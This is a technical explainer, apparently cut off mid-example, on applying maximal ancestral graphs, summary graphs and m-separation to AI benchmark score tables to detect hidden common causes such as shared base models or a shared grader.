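# Testing AI evaluation results for hidden common causes with ancestral and summary graphs

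## Score tables, shared causes and conditional independence

Developers and outside evaluators test AI models with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a scoring rule, and with red-team exercises, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour. They record the outcomes in a score table, with models on one side and benchmarks, questions or prompts on the other. Entries in the table may agree because of something it leaves out, such as overlapping training data, one pretrained model underneath several products, or one automated grader that marked every answer. They are therefore not necessarily separate pieces of evidence, though readers often count them that way. A hidden common cause, or latent confounder, is an unobserved factor that influences two or more observed results. Maximal ancestral graphs and summary graphs are diagrams that represent the independences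 remaining among observed results when an analyst leaves such factors out. No published study appears to have applied either kind directly to AI evaluation results, so their use here needs justification.

The Open LLM Leaderboard, which the company Hugging Face ran for openly available models, gave each model six scores, including one from BBH, a set of hard reasoning tasks, and one from MMLU-Pro, an exam in 14 subjects. *BenchScope* (Sha and Zhao, 2026) compared these two scores across 4,576 models and found a rank correlation of 0.96, where 1 would mean that both tests put the models in the same order. High scores on both may therefore be one piece of evidence reported twice, but the leaderboard's average counted them as two. Other pairs overlap far less. For example, IFEval, a test of following instructions, and MuSR, a test of multi-step reasoning, correlate at 0.32.

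Sha and Zhao computed the whole suite's effective dimensionality, which is 1 when every test ranks the models alike and 6 when the six tests vary equally and without correlation. The result was 1.7. Dropping MMLU-Pro changed it by less than 0.02, while dropping IFEval changed it by 0.30. Such overlap distorts averages because capabilities that several benchmarks measure get disproportionate weight, as *A Statistical Audit of Physical AI Benchmark Redundancy* (2026) points out.

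Newer score tables look much the same. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many*, took twelve benchmarks from a leaderboard of frontier models in July 2026, covering 96 model configurations. Every pair of benchmarks was positively correlated, with a mean rank correlation of 0.79. Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, gathered public scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks. Their method uses a model's scores on five well-chosen benchmarks to predict the rest of its published scores, with a median error of 3.93 points.

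### One table, three analyses

Every correlation is computed across units, each of which counts as one observation. In a table that records each model's answer to each question on each run, the unit can be a model, a question or a run.

| Variables | Unit | Hidden common causes that can appear |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks | A model | Base model, scale, training data |
| Models | A question | Question difficulty, material in both models' training data |
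| Questions | A repeated run of one model | A random seed or prompt that the whole run shares |

The right-hand column follows from the rule that a factor can make two results move together only if it varies between units. Scale differs between models, so it can raise BBH and MMLU-Pro scores together. It is constant across repeated runs of a single model, so it cannot make the two scores correlate across those runs.

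When models are the units, a good candidate for a shared cause of their scores is the base model, the pretrained model that developers fine-tune. Jin, Syrgkanis and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Hierarchical Latent Capabilities of Language Models via Causal Representation Learning*, draw it as a shared parent of every capability behind the six leaderboard scores. The leaderboard did not list the base model directly, so they inferred it from other columns for 3,360 of the 4,576 models. For the rest, it stays hidden.

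When each question is a unit, the comparison is between models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. If each had picked at random among the three wrong options, they would have agreed one third of the time. A misleading question could cause this extra agreement, as could a false statement in both models' training data.

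*Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* (Ali, 2026) argues that a model's knowledge is the same on every run. Knowledge therefore cannot explain why, over repeated runs, one model answers two questions correctly on the same runs and incorrectly on the others, but a shared seed or prompt can.

A clean result for one choice of unit therefore doesn't guarantee a clean result for another, and even a small change of unit can matter. Zhu measured the share of the variance common to the twelve benchmarks that falls on a single leading factor, and how far that share drops after adjusting for release date. With configurations as units, where one model at several reasoning settings fills several rows, the drop was 14.9 percentage points, just short of the 15-point threshold Zhu had set in advance. With one row per distinct model, the drop was 24.1 points, which exceeded the threshold.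 The two estimates are still compatible, because the uncertainty interval around the smaller one ran from −5.3 to 32.7.

### Chains, forks and colliders

A directed acyclic graph, or DAG, represents variables as points and direct causal influences as arrows, and no path along the arrows leads back to its start. A variable is a parent of any variable its arrows point to, and an ancestor of any variable that can be reached from it by following the arrows. If the causal Markov condition holds, the joint probability of all the variables is the product of each variable's probability given its parents (derived in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Markov Condition*). Zhang (2008), in *Causal Reasoning with Ancestral Graphs*, calls a set of variables causally sufficient if it contains every common direct cause of any two of its members. The causal Markov condition tends to fail without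 causal sufficiency, which score tables almost always lack.

The missing arrows represent conditional independence. Results A and B are conditionally independent given C if, once C is known, learning A does not change the probability of any value of B. For example, BBH and MMLU-Pro scores would be conditionally independent given the base model if, among the fine-tuned versions of any one base model, BBH scores did not help predict MMLU-Pro scores.

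Analysts often marginalise over variables or condition on them without noticing. Marginalising over a variable means leaving it out and keeping the joint distribution of the others, as leaderboards do with training data. Conditioning on a variable means holding it fixed, or keeping only the cases with certain values of it. For example, someone who compares only models with seven billion parameters has conditioned on size.

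The effect of marginalising or conditioning depends on the direction of the arrows. In a chain, the arrows follow one another, as in training compute → reasoning ability → maths score. In a fork, the middle variable is a common cause of the other two, as in BBH ← scale → MMLU-Pro. In both structures, marginalising over the middle variable leaves the two ends dependent, and conditioning on it makes them independent. Zhang notes that a three-variable chain therefore cannot be distinguished from a fork using observational data without strong assumptions about the form of the distribution.

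A collider is a variable on a path at which two arrowheads meet. Unlike conditioning on a common cause, conditioning on a collider can make independent variables dependent. Suppose that a laboratory releases a model if it is either very capable or very safe, and that the two qualities are unrelated among all the models it trains. They will be negatively related among the released models, because any released model that is not very capable must be very safe. *Causal Inference Sequence Part II* gives the example of wet grass. Whether a randomly timed sprinkler is on gives no information about the weather, but if the grass is wet and the sprinkler is off, it has probably rained. Wermuth (2015), in *Graphical Markov models, unifying results and their interpretation*, gives an example from survey data on American banks in the 1980s. Men and women had equal chances of higher education, and both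 education and being male raised pay, so at any given salary the women had more education than the men.

### A fork in numbers

Take two benchmark scores, A and B, each standardised to mean 0 and variance 1, and let each load 0.6 on a hidden factor F, also standardised:

A = 0.6 F + e₁  and  B = 0.6 F + e₂

The terms e₁ and e₂ are noise with variance 0.64, independent of F and of each other. A and B have only F in common, so their correlation is 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. To see what happens with F held fixed, use the partial correlation, for which Wermuth gives the standard formula:

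ρ(A,B | F) = [ρ(A,B) − ρ(A,F) ρ(B,F)] / √[(1 − ρ(A,F)²)(1 − ρ(B,F)²)]

The numerator is 0.36 − 0.36, and the correlation disappears.

Analysts don't observe F in practice, so they condition on a proxy, which removes only part of the dependence between A and B. If the proxy correlates at 0.8 with F and has no other link to the scores, the same formula leaves a correlation of about 0.17 between A and B. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, found a similar pattern in real scores. Across 19 subtasks of BBH, the average correlation was 0.64, and it fell to 0.48 after Kearns removed the part of each score that parameter count predicts. Size therefore accounts for some of the dependence. The rest may come from other shared causes or from parameter count being a crude measure of scale, and the two averages are consistent with either explanation.

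Selecting models based on a common effect of two scores, known as a collider, can produce a stronger dependence between the scores than a hidden common cause that correlates just as strongly with them. Suppose scores A and B are independent and each correlates at 0.6 with a common effect. Holding that effect fixed gives them a partial correlation of −0.36 / 0.64, or about −0.56.

### d-separation and faithfulness

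Larger graphs have many paths between two results, and d-separation is the rule for checking them. A set of conditioning variables blocks a path if one of the path's non-colliders is in the set. It also blocks the path if there is a collider on it such that neither the collider nor any of its descendants is in the set. When the set blocks every path between A and B, it d-separates them, and the graph implies that they are independent given the set. (m-separation extends this rule to graphs with further kinds of edge.)

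In one possible graph, scale influences both a model's maths score and its reasoning score, and both scores influence whether the model becomes well known enough to enter a curated list. Conditioning on scale blocks the path through the fork. But an analyst who works from the list has already conditioned on entry to it, which is a collider, and this opens another path between the scores, so they stay dependent however carefully the analyst adjusts for scale.

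In Sha and Zhao, the benchmarks MATH and MuSR correlate at about +0.50 across the full leaderboard but at −0.64 in a curated subset of 188 models, which over-represents well-known ones. Controlling for parameter count within the subset barely changes the figure. Sha and Zhao attribute the reversal largely to a different mix of model sizes and suspect that selection or training style explains the rest. An open collider could produce that remaining effect, though they did not test for one.

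d-separation runs from the graph to the data. Anyone who wants to learn the graph has to go the other way and treat an independence in the data as a sign that the graph separates the two variables. Faithfulness is the assumption that permits this: the data contain no independences beyond those the graph implies. To see how it could fail, let A and B both load 0.6 on scale again, and add a second hidden factor, say the balance of maths and conversation in the fine-tuning data, on which A loads 0.6 and B loads −0.6. The correlation is 0.36 − 0.36 = 0, and two hidden common causes have left no trace in it. *Graphical Causal Models* describes such a case as an "elaborate conspiracy" that almost any change in the distributions would destroy.

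Exact cancellation is unlikely, but near-cancellation is a more practical worry for score tables. If the correlation between MATH and MuSR scores can be clearly positive in one population of models and clearly negative in another, some mixture of the two could have a correlation close to zero, which would be indistinguishable from independence in a small sample.

### Dependence, hidden cause, identity

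Three questions about a pair of results are easy to confuse: whether the results are dependent, whether a hidden common cause produces the dependence, and what that cause is.

Dependence is the easiest to establish, given a unit of analysis and enough data. *AI Cartography* (2026) describes two extreme positions. The first is that every benchmark measures its own ability, uncorrelated with the others, which is the naive assumption behind many leaderboards. The second is that one general ability explains everything that benchmarks share. A correlation of 0.96 between BBH and MMLU-Pro rules out the first position but does not establish the second.

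Besides a hidden common cause, dependence between results can come from selection or from one result directly influencing the next. For example, a developer may see a poor score and retrain the model before running another test.

Identifying the hidden common cause is harder still. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 forecasting questions and found that their errors correlate at 0.74 to 0.82. It suggests overlapping training data, similar fine-tuning on human feedback and similar architecture as explanations, but the correlation would look the same under any of them. Similarly, Zhu notes that when all the benchmarks in a table correlate positively, a single capability could be the reason, but so could separate capabilities that have all risen as newer models came out.

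For someone who counts passed tests as assurance, what matters most is what the common cause is. Two good safety tests should agree across models, because a model's actual safety should be a common cause of both results. The tests provide independent assurance only if their results are independent given the model's actual safety, so that among unsafe models, a miss by one test doesn't make a miss by another more likely. Suppose that each of three tests misses 10% of unsafe models. If the misses are independent, all three tests miss the same model 0.1% of the time. Now suppose that the tests share a grader with a blind spot covering 8% of unsafe models, and that their other misses are independent and bring each test's total to 10%. All three then miss about 8% of unsafe models, eighty times as many, although each test's own miss rate is unchanged.

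## Maximal ancestral graphs and m-separation

A DAG can represent a shared cause, such as a grader's blind spot, only if that cause is one of its variables. People who analyse score tables rarely have data on such a cause, so they need a graph of the observed results alone that still implies the right independences. Richardson and Spirtes (2002) show in *Ancestral Graph Markov Models* that sometimes no DAG over the observed results can do this, and define a larger class of graphs, maximal ancestral graphs (MAGs), that always includes a suitable one.

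### Two treatments and one hidden cause

The example is two successive experiments on the same patients. A randomised treatment t1 affects an outcome y1, and later another randomised treatment t2 affects an outcome y2. The patient's underlying health h, which nobody records, affects both outcomes. Treatment t1 does not affect y2. *Markov equivalence for ancestral graphs* (Ali, Richardson and Spirtes, 2009) uses a version with AIDS patients. The drug AZT causes an infection as a side effect, another treatment changes the CD4 count (a measure of disease progression), and health influences both the infection and the count.

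The same graph can describe an evaluation. Suppose a developer fine-tunes many models and draws at random, for each model, how much extra training it gets for each of two benchmarks. Call the two amounts t1 and t2 and the two scores y1 and y2. Let h be the amount of useful material in the model's pretraining data, which differs between base models and helps with both benchmarks. Suppose also, for now, that training for one benchmark does nothing for the other. The DAG is

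t1 → y1 ← h → y2 ← t2

To add numbers, let all the variables be jointly normal with mean 0 and variance 1, and let

y1 = 0.5 t1 + 0.6 h + e₁  and  y2 = 0.5 t2 + 0.6 h + e₂

where the independent noise terms have variance 0.39. As in the earlier fork with the same hidden loadings, the scores correlate at 0.36. The correlation between t1 and y2 is 0, as are those between t2 and y1 and between the two treatments.

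If h is left out, a DAG over the other four variables needs an arrow between y1 and y2, because no conditioning set makes the scores independent. If the arrow points from y1 to y2, the path from t1 through y1 to y2 is open, whichever way the edge between t1 and y1 points, and the graph no longer implies that t1 and y2 are independent. If the arrow points from y2 to y1, the same problem arises for t2 and y1. Adding more arrows can't help, since they only remove independences. DAGs are therefore not closed under marginalisation, so leaving a variable out of a DAG can produce a set of independences that no DAG over the remaining variables represents.

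Richardson and Spirtes describe what a conventional analysis would do here. The analyst puts the variables in time order, rejects every DAG that implies a false independence, and ends up with one that has an additional arrow from t1 to y2. With the numbers above and plenty of data, the fitted equation for the second score would be

y2 = 0.48 y1 − 0.24 t1 + 0.5 t2 + noise

If the fitted DAG is read causally, extra training for the first benchmark directly lowers the second score by 0.24 and raises it by 0.5 × 0.48 = 0.24 through the first score. The training actually has no effect by either route. The DAG matches the zero correlation between t1 and y2 only because these two effects cancel exactly, and faithfulness rules out such cancellations.

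### The edges of an ancestral graph

Richardson and Spirtes avoid the problem by allowing two more kinds of edge. Besides arrows, their graphs can have bidirected edges (↔), with an arrowhead at each end, and undirected edges (—), with none. The MAG for the example is

t1 → y1 ↔ y2 ← t2

A graph with these edges is ancestral if it meets two conditions. They use the term "anterior", which slightly extends "ancestor". A is anterior to B if a path of undirected edges and arrows leads from A to B, with every arrow pointing towards B.

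1. If an edge between A and B has an arrowhead at A, then A is not anterior to B.
2. If A is an end of an undirected edge, then no edge has an arrowhead at A.

The first condition rules out directed cycles and any bidirected edge between A and B when a chain of arrows leads from one to the other. Together, the conditions imply that each pair of nodes has at most one edge, a restriction that summary graphs lift.

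The edges have a meaning in terms of the underlying DAG, which may contain hidden variables and selection variables. A selection variable determines which cases enter the data, so anyone who works with those data has conditioned on it. Hou, Park and Li (2026), in *Statistical Inference for Causal Discovery under Selection and Latent Variables*, state the rule as four cases, two of which are mirror images:

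| Edge | What it means in the underlying DAG |
|---|---|
| A → B | A is an ancestor of B or of a selection variable; B is not an ancestor of A or of any selection variable |
| A ↔ B | Neither is an ancestor of the other or of any selection variable |
| A — B | Each is an ancestor of the other or of a selection variable |

Without selection, undirected edges do not occur, A → B means that A is an ancestor of B, and A ↔ B means that neither variable causes the other. In the last case, Zhang infers that the two variables have a hidden common cause. That cause may influence one of them through other observed variables.

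### m-separation

m-separation extends d-separation to these graphs. The arrowheads that meet at a collider can now belong to bidirected edges. Let Z be a set of variables that does not include X or Y. A path between X and Y is m-connecting given Z if

- no non-collider on the path is in Z, and
- every collider on the path is in Z or is an ancestor of a member of Z.

If no path between X and Y is m-connecting given Z, then Z m-separates them, and the graph implies that they are independent given Z.

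The example has six pairs of variables, and each pair has four possible conditioning sets, since an analyst can condition on either, both or neither of the other two variables. The table gives the result for all 24 combinations. The numbers are correlations, or partial correlations where the conditioning set is not empty.

| Pair | Sets that m-separate the pair | Sets that leave it connected |
|---|---|---|
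| t1, y1 | None | All four (0.50 to 0.55) |
| t2, y2 | None | All four (0.50 to 0.55) |
| y1, y2 | None | Empty set (0.36); either treatment (0.42); both treatments (0.48) |
| t1, y2 | Empty set; t2 | y1 (−0.22); y1 and t2 (−0.26) |
| t2, y1 | Empty set; t1 | y2 (−0.22); y2 and t1 (−0.26) |
| t1, t2 | Empty set; y1; y2 | y1 and y2 (0.15) |

The only path between t1 and y2 is t1 → y1 ↔ y2, on which y1 is a collider. The path is therefore closed until someone conditions on y1. The partial correlation is then

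ρ(t1,y2 | y1) = (0 − 0.5 × 0.36) / √[(1 − 0.5²)(1 − 0.36²)] ≈ −0.22

The sign is negative because, among models with the same first score, those with more extra training tend to have had less help from their pretraining data, and so tend to do worse on the second benchmark. The path between the two treatments has two colliders, y1 and y2, so it opens only when an analyst conditions on both.

In *Markov properties for mixed graphs*, Sadeghi and Lauritzen (2014) prove that a set m-separates two groups of variables exactly when it m-separates every member of one from every member of the other. Independence in normal distributions has the same property, but independence in general does not. A variable can be independent of each of two others and still depend on the two together. Pairwise tests on pass/fail results are therefore not enough to show that whole groups of results are independent.

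### Maximality and inducing paths

In a DAG, if two variables have no arrow between them, some conditioning set makes them independent. An ancestral graph can lack this property. Zhang gives an example with four variables, which could be four test results:

C ↔ A ↔ B ↔ D, together with A → D and B → C

C and D have no edge between them, but no conditioning set separates them. If the set leaves out A, the path C ↔ A → D is open, because A is a non-collider on it. If the set leaves out B, the path C ← B ↔ D is open for the same reason. Conditioning on both closes these two paths but opens C ↔ A ↔ B ↔ D, because A and B are colliders on it.

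That last path is an inducing path, meaning that every variable between its ends is a collider and an ancestor of one of the ends. As Ali and colleagues explain, no conditioning set can block an inducing path. If all its colliders are in the set or have descendants in it, the path itself is open. If not, a directed path from one of the colliders to an end provides another open route.

An ancestral graph is maximal if, for every pair of vertices without an edge between them, some set m-separates the two. This holds exactly when no such pair has an inducing path between them. The graph is called maximal because adding any edge would change its independences. Richardson and Spirtes prove that every ancestral graph can be made maximal by adding bidirected edges, and that there is only one way to do it. In Zhang's graph, the added edge is C ↔ D. C and D need not have a hidden cause that acts directly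 on both, since the hidden cause of C and A already affects D through A.

### From a DAG to a MAG

The projection turns a DAG with hidden and selection variables into a MAG over the observed variables. It uses a broader definition of an inducing path, which allows paths in the DAG to pass through hidden variables. Every non-collider on the path must be hidden, and every collider must be an ancestor of an endpoint or of a selection variable.

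1. For each pair of observed variables, draw an edge if the DAG has an inducing path between them.
2. At each end of the edge, put an arrowhead if the variable there is not an ancestor of the other variable or of any selection variable. Otherwise, leave a tail.

The first step requires checking only one conditioning set, which consists of the selection variables and all observed variables that are ancestors of either member of the pair or of a selection variable. If that set does not d-separate the pair, no other set will.

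In the two-treatment DAG, h is hidden and there is no selection. The arrows t1 → y1 and t2 → y2 are inducing paths with no intermediate nodes, so both pairs get an edge. The path y1 ← h → y2 is also an inducing path because its only non-collider is hidden, so the scores y1 and y2 get an edge. On the path t1 → y1 ← h → y2, the collider y1 is not an ancestor of t1 or y2, so t1 and y2 get no edge. The remaining two pairs get no edge for the same reason. In the second step, the first two edges become arrows because t1 is an ancestor of y1 and t2 is an ancestor of y2. Neither score is an ancestor of the other, so the edge between them gets two arrowheads.

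Richardson and Spirtes prove that the projection always produces a MAG that implies exactly the independences among the observed variables that the DAG implies for the selected cases. Projecting in stages, in any order, gives the same graph as projecting all at once. For example, an analyst can leave out pretraining data first and a shared grader later.

Selection can change the graph a lot. Suppose the developer publishes a model's results only if its first score is good. This adds a selection variable s and an arrow y1 → s to the DAG. Both t1 and y1 are now ancestors of s, so the edge between them becomes undirected. Since y1 is the collider on the path t1 → y1 ← h → y2, that path is now an inducing path, and t1 and y2 get an edge. The resulting MAG has the edges t1 — y1, t1 → y2, y1 → y2 and t2 → y2. Two of its arrows, t1 → y2 and y1 → y2, start from variables that have no effect on y2.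 They are arrows only because t1 and y1 are ancestors of s. Reading arrows as causes therefore requires grounds for believing that the results were not selected in this way.

### What forces the bidirected edge

The projection starts from a known DAG, but an analyst who has only the correlations can still infer the bidirected edge between the scores, assuming faithfulness.

Three pairs stay dependent given every conditioning set: t1 and y1, t2 and y2, and the two scores. The MAG has an edge for each pair and, because it is maximal, no others. The edges form a single path from t1 through y1 and y2 to t2. If y1 were a non-collider on this path, the part from t1 to y2 would be open with an empty conditioning set, and t1 and y2 would be dependent. Their correlation is 0, so y1 must be a collider, and the edge between the scores has an arrowhead at y1. By the same argument, this edge also has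 an arrowhead at y2, because the correlation between t2 and y1 is 0.

An edge with two arrowheads, called a bidirected edge, means that neither score influences the other and that something hidden connects them. Selection alone can't produce this edge, since Richardson and Spirtes prove that conditioning on variables in a DAG never creates a bidirected edge if no variables are left out. But the hidden cause could be a lenient grader rather than shared pretraining data.

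The 0.36 correlation between the scores is not enough to support this conclusion. We also need t1 and t2, each of which is related to one score and unrelated to the other. Most score tables have no such variables. If every pair of columns is correlated given every conditioning set, the MAG has an edge between every pair, so there are no missing edges to reason from.

### When training for one benchmark helps with the other

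The argument holds only if extra training for the first benchmark leaves the second score unchanged. This is a strong assumption for benchmarks that overlap as much as BBH and MMLU-Pro.

Suppose that t1 also raises y2. The MAG gains the arrow t1 → y2 and keeps y1 ↔ y2, but because t1 and y2 are now dependent, the arrowhead at y1 can no longer be inferred from the data. The only remaining independence is between t2 and the pair (t1, y1). A DAG with no hidden variable, in which the first score influences the second, implies the same independence. The analyst can still conclude that the second score does not influence the first, but no longer has evidence for a hidden common cause. If t2 also raises y1, only the two treatments are independent of each other, and the analyst cannot determine either end of the edge between the scores.

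Spillover is worse when t1 affects y2 with a loading of 0.24. The correlation between t1 and y2 is then 0.24, and the correlation between the scores rises to 0.36 + 0.5 × 0.24 = 0.48. The numerator of the partial correlation of t1 and y2 given y1 is therefore 0.24 − 0.5 × 0.48 = 0. The data look exactly like those from a chain t1 → y1 → y2, in which the first score influences the second and there is no hidden common cause. This violates faithfulness, and loadings close to 0.24 cause nearly the same problem. With a loading of 0.30, the partial correlation is only 0.06, which would be hard to distinguish from zero in a table of a hundred models.

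Knowing how the evaluation was run can make up for the lost independence. If the developer freezes the model's weights before running either benchmark, neither score can influence the other. With a spillover of 0.24, the scores still correlate at 0.50 when both treatments are held fixed. Without selection, only a hidden common cause could explain this correlation. The conclusion depends on the frozen weights and the randomisation, because the pattern of independences is also compatible with an arrow from one score to the other.

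### An arrow does not exclude a hidden common cause

A bidirected edge appears only where neither variable is an ancestor of the other. If one is an ancestor of the other, any edge between them in the MAG is an arrow, whether or not they also share a hidden cause, so the absence of a bidirected edge is not evidence against confounding.

In the earlier example, the developer retrains a model after a poor first score, so y1 influences y2 while h still affects both. The MAG has the arrow y1 → y2, which does not indicate that h exists. But y1 is a collider on the path t1 → y1 ← h → y2 and is now an ancestor of y2, so the path is inducing and the MAG also has the arrow t1 → y2. Without h, conditioning on y1 would separate t1 from y2, and the MAG would not have this second arrow.

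Zhang uses such missing edges to distinguish visible arrows from invisible ones. In the simplest case, an arrow A → B is visible if some variable C has an edge with an arrowhead at A but no edge with B. C may also be connected to A by a longer path, if the path ends with an arrowhead at A and every variable between them is a collider on the path and a parent of B. If the arrow is visible, A and B have no hidden common cause in any DAG that the MAG represents. If it is invisible, at least one of those DAGs has a hidden variable that is a parent of both.

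In the retraining example, y1 → y2 is invisible because t1 and t2 both have edges with y2. Without h, t1 would have no edge with y2, so y1 → y2 would be visible, which would rule out confounding. The spillover of 0.24 produces the same pattern even though h exists and the first score has no influence on the second. An analyst who assumed faithfulness in that case would find a visible arrow from the first score to the second and wrongly rule out a hidden common cause.

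Even the arrow t1 → y1 in the original example is invisible, since no edge has an arrowhead at t1. The developer's random draw, not the graph, rules out a hidden common cause of the extra training and the score. The graph could have been the same if developers had chosen the amount of training themselves, perhaps giving more to models that already looked promising.

Interventions can distinguish the two possibilities more systematically. Hou and colleagues add an indicator to the graph for each experiment that changes one variable's mechanism. Without selection, an arrow from A's indicator to another variable B means that A influences B and that a path of hidden confounding also connects them. In the retraining example, t1 could serve as the indicator for y1 if it affects y2 only through y1. Hou and colleagues prove that intervening on each observed variable separately is enough to determine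 their graph, except for the edges between indicators and their own targets, and that in the worst case all of these interventions are necessary.

Other methods use more than independences. In *FoundCause*, Blöbaum, Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan (2026) trained a neural network on simulated datasets to output, for each pair of variables, the probability of a hidden common cause and the probability of an arrow in a given direction. The network also uses asymmetries in the data, such as those from skewed distributions. It therefore relies on real data resembling the simulations, an assumption that a MAG does not require.

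### Why not model the hidden variable?

An alternative is to keep h in the model and estimate its effects, as in factor analysis. Richardson and Spirtes accept this when much is known about how the data arose, but give several reasons against it in other cases. Latent-variable models are not always identified, meaning that different parameter values can fit the data equally well. Their likelihood can have several peaks, and conclusions can be very sensitive to assumptions about the unobserved variables. They generally lack a well-defined dimension, without which standard tests and criteria such as BIC cannot penalise complexity. An analyst could also add any number of hidden variables, so the set of candidate models is infinite.

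The first problem affects the two-treatment example. The scores' loadings on h are both 0.6, but loadings of 0.8 and 0.45 give the same correlation of 0.36, and no amount of data on the four observed variables could distinguish the two pairs. The MAG has a single parameter for the bidirected edge, the covariance of 0.36 between the scores' error terms. For normal data, it has 11 parameters: four means, four variances and one for each of the three edges. An unrestricted model has 14, and the difference of three corresponds to the three zero correlations, which an analyst can test.

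Replacing a DAG with its MAG loses information, some of it testable, because different DAGs can have the same MAG. Richardson and Spirtes consider three variables with a bidirected edge between each pair. The MAG implies no independences, so it is compatible with any correlations. But they show that if each edge stood for a separate hidden cause of just that pair, at least one of the three correlations would have to be below 1/√2, or about 0.71.

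Positive correlations must meet a stricter limit. Each variable has variance 1 and loads on two independent hidden causes, so the product of its two loadings is at most 1/2. The product of the three correlations equals the product of all six loadings, which is at most 1/8. At least one correlation must therefore be 0.5 or lower.

Zhu's twelve benchmarks exceed this limit. For their mean rank correlation to be 0.79, at least 38 of the 66 pairs must correlate above 0.5. Whenever more than 36 pairs do, some three benchmarks must all correlate above 0.5 with one another. If the scores are roughly normal, separate hidden causes for each pair cannot explain those three correlations. Unless there is selection or some scores influence others, at least one hidden cause must affect all three benchmarks. The MAG would be the same triangle of bidirected edges whether the hidden causes were separate for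 each pair or shared by all three, so the evidence for a shared cause comes from the size of the correlations.

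## Summary graphs and the confounding they keep visible

When one result influences another and the two also share a hidden common cause, a summary graph can have an arrow for the influence and a second edge for the hidden cause, while a MAG has only the arrow. *Probability distributions with summary graph structure* (Wermuth, 2011) recommends summary graphs especially for planning a study, when a researcher already has a hypothesis about how the data arise and is deciding which variables to record.

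### Two sets of variables and one double edge

The variables in a summary graph fall into two sets, u and v. The set v contains the remaining ancestors of the variables the analyst has conditioned on, and u contains everything else. Without selection, v is empty.

- Within u, the graph can have arrows and dashed lines. A dashed line means the same as a bidirected edge in a MAG, so it appears as ↔ below.
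- Within v, all edges are full lines, which correspond to the undirected edges of a MAG.
- Between the two sets, there are only arrows, and they point from v to u.

Two variables in u can have both an arrow and a bidirected edge between them. No other double edge is possible. The arrows never form a cycle, but a bidirected edge can join a variable to one of its ancestors, which is not allowed in an ancestral graph.

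### Removing variables one at a time

An analyst can build a summary graph from a DAG, or from a larger summary graph, by removing one variable at a time. Before removing each variable, the analyst adds edges between its neighbours. Wermuth lists the possible cases in a table. In the version below, t is a variable to marginalise over and s is a variable to condition on.

| New edge | Paths through t | Path through s or an ancestor of s |
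|---|---|---|
| A ← B | A ← t ← B; A ← t — B; A ↔ t — B | A ↔ s ← B |
| A ↔ B | A ← t → B; A ← t ↔ B | A ↔ s ↔ B |
| A — B | A — t ← B; A — t — B | A → s ← B |

In all ten cases, the new edge has an arrowhead at A if the old path had one there, and likewise at B. Marginalising adds an edge only where t is a non-collider, and conditioning adds one only where the middle variable is a collider. The full procedure follows.

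1. Add the edges from the table for t. Then, ignoring edges that involve t, add those for s and for each ancestor of s.
2. Move the ancestors of s into v. Turn every edge within v into a full line and every edge between v and u into an arrow from v to u.
3. If a pair has several edges of the same kind, keep one. Delete t and s.

We add the arrow y1 → s to the two-treatment DAG, t1 → y1 ← h → y2 ← t2, because the developer publishes only models with a good first score. Removing h gives y1 ↔ y2. The ancestors of s are y1 and t1, and y1 is a collider on t1 → y1 ↔ y2, so t1 → y2 appears. In the second step, t1 → y1 becomes a full line and y1 ↔ y2 becomes y1 → y2. The resulting graph is the same as the MAG and has no bidirected edge. A summary graph therefore reliably records confounding only when the analyst has marginalised without conditioning.

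The retraining example, in which y1 influences y2 while h still affects both, has no selection. Removing h adds y1 ↔ y2 and leaves the arrow y1 → y2 in place:

t1 → y1,  y1 → y2,  y1 ↔ y2,  t2 → y2

### The same independences as the MAG

Wermuth's path criterion for reading independences from a summary graph is m-separation, except that a path reaching a double edge can follow either of the two edges.

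The construction preserves these independences because each new edge has the same marks at its ends as the path it replaces. If an open path runs through h, h's neighbours on the path are colliders after the replacement only if they were colliders before, so the shortened path is open under the same conditioning sets. Sadeghi (2011) proves more generally, in *Stable mixed graphs*, that the summary graph and the ancestral graph derived from the same DAG, with the same hidden and selection variables, imply the same independences.

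The summary graph and the MAG can still have different edges. In the retraining example, the summary graph has no edge between t1 and y2, but no conditioning set makes them independent. If we condition on nothing, the path t1 → y1 → y2 is open. Conditioning on y1 closes that path but opens t1 → y1 ↔ y2. Richardson and Spirtes count this as a disadvantage, since people tend to assume that some conditioning set will separate two variables with no edge between them. The MAG adds the arrow t1 → y2, so each of its missing edges represents an independence.

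Sadeghi describes how to convert a summary graph into a maximal ancestral graph. Where K is an ancestor of B, the method adds A → B for each A → K ↔ B in the summary graph and A ↔ B for each A ↔ K ↔ B. It then replaces each bidirected edge between a variable and its ancestor with an arrow from the ancestor, and finally adds any edges that maximality requires. In the retraining example, this adds t1 → y2 and removes y1 ↔ y2.

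In general, we cannot recover the summary graph from the MAG, because the MAG would be the same if h did not exist and t1 affected y2 directly. For the same reason, FCI, a search algorithm that relies on independences, fails to flag some confounded pairs.

### Direct confounding can reverse a sign

Wermuth uses an example with four variables to show what the MAG's arrow can hide. In an evaluation version of it, suppose a developer has many teams, each fine-tuning one model. The developer randomly chooses how much domain data, say legal text, to offer each team (Y3). Each team decides how much to use (Y2), and an evaluator later records a benchmark score (Y1). The teams' data pipelines differ in quality (Y4), which nobody records. A better pipeline lets a team use more of the legal text and also raises the score. The legal text itself lowers the score, perhaps because it displaces more useful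 training data.

With every variable standardised, the equations are

Y1 = α Y2 + δ Y4 + ε₁  and  Y2 = λ Y3 + γ Y4 + ε₂

Let α = −0.3, γ = 0.6, δ = 0.7 and λ = 0.5. Removing Y4 gives a summary graph with Y3 → Y2, Y2 → Y1 and Y2 ↔ Y1. The arrow from Y2 to Y1 still has the coefficient α, and the bidirected edge represents the covariance, γδ = 0.42, that the pipeline creates between the two error terms.

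The MAG has an arrow between each pair of observed variables, and its coefficients come from ordinary regression. For Y1, this means regressing the score on both the amount used and the amount offered. At a given offer, use above what the offer predicts is a sign of a good pipeline. The best linear guess of pipeline quality is

E(Y4 | Y2, Y3) = γ / (1 − λ²) × (Y2 − λ Y3) = 0.8 (Y2 − 0.5 Y3)

Substituting this into the equation for the score gives

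E(Y1 | Y2, Y3) = −0.3 Y2 + 0.7 × 0.8 (Y2 − 0.5 Y3) = 0.26 Y2 − 0.28 Y3

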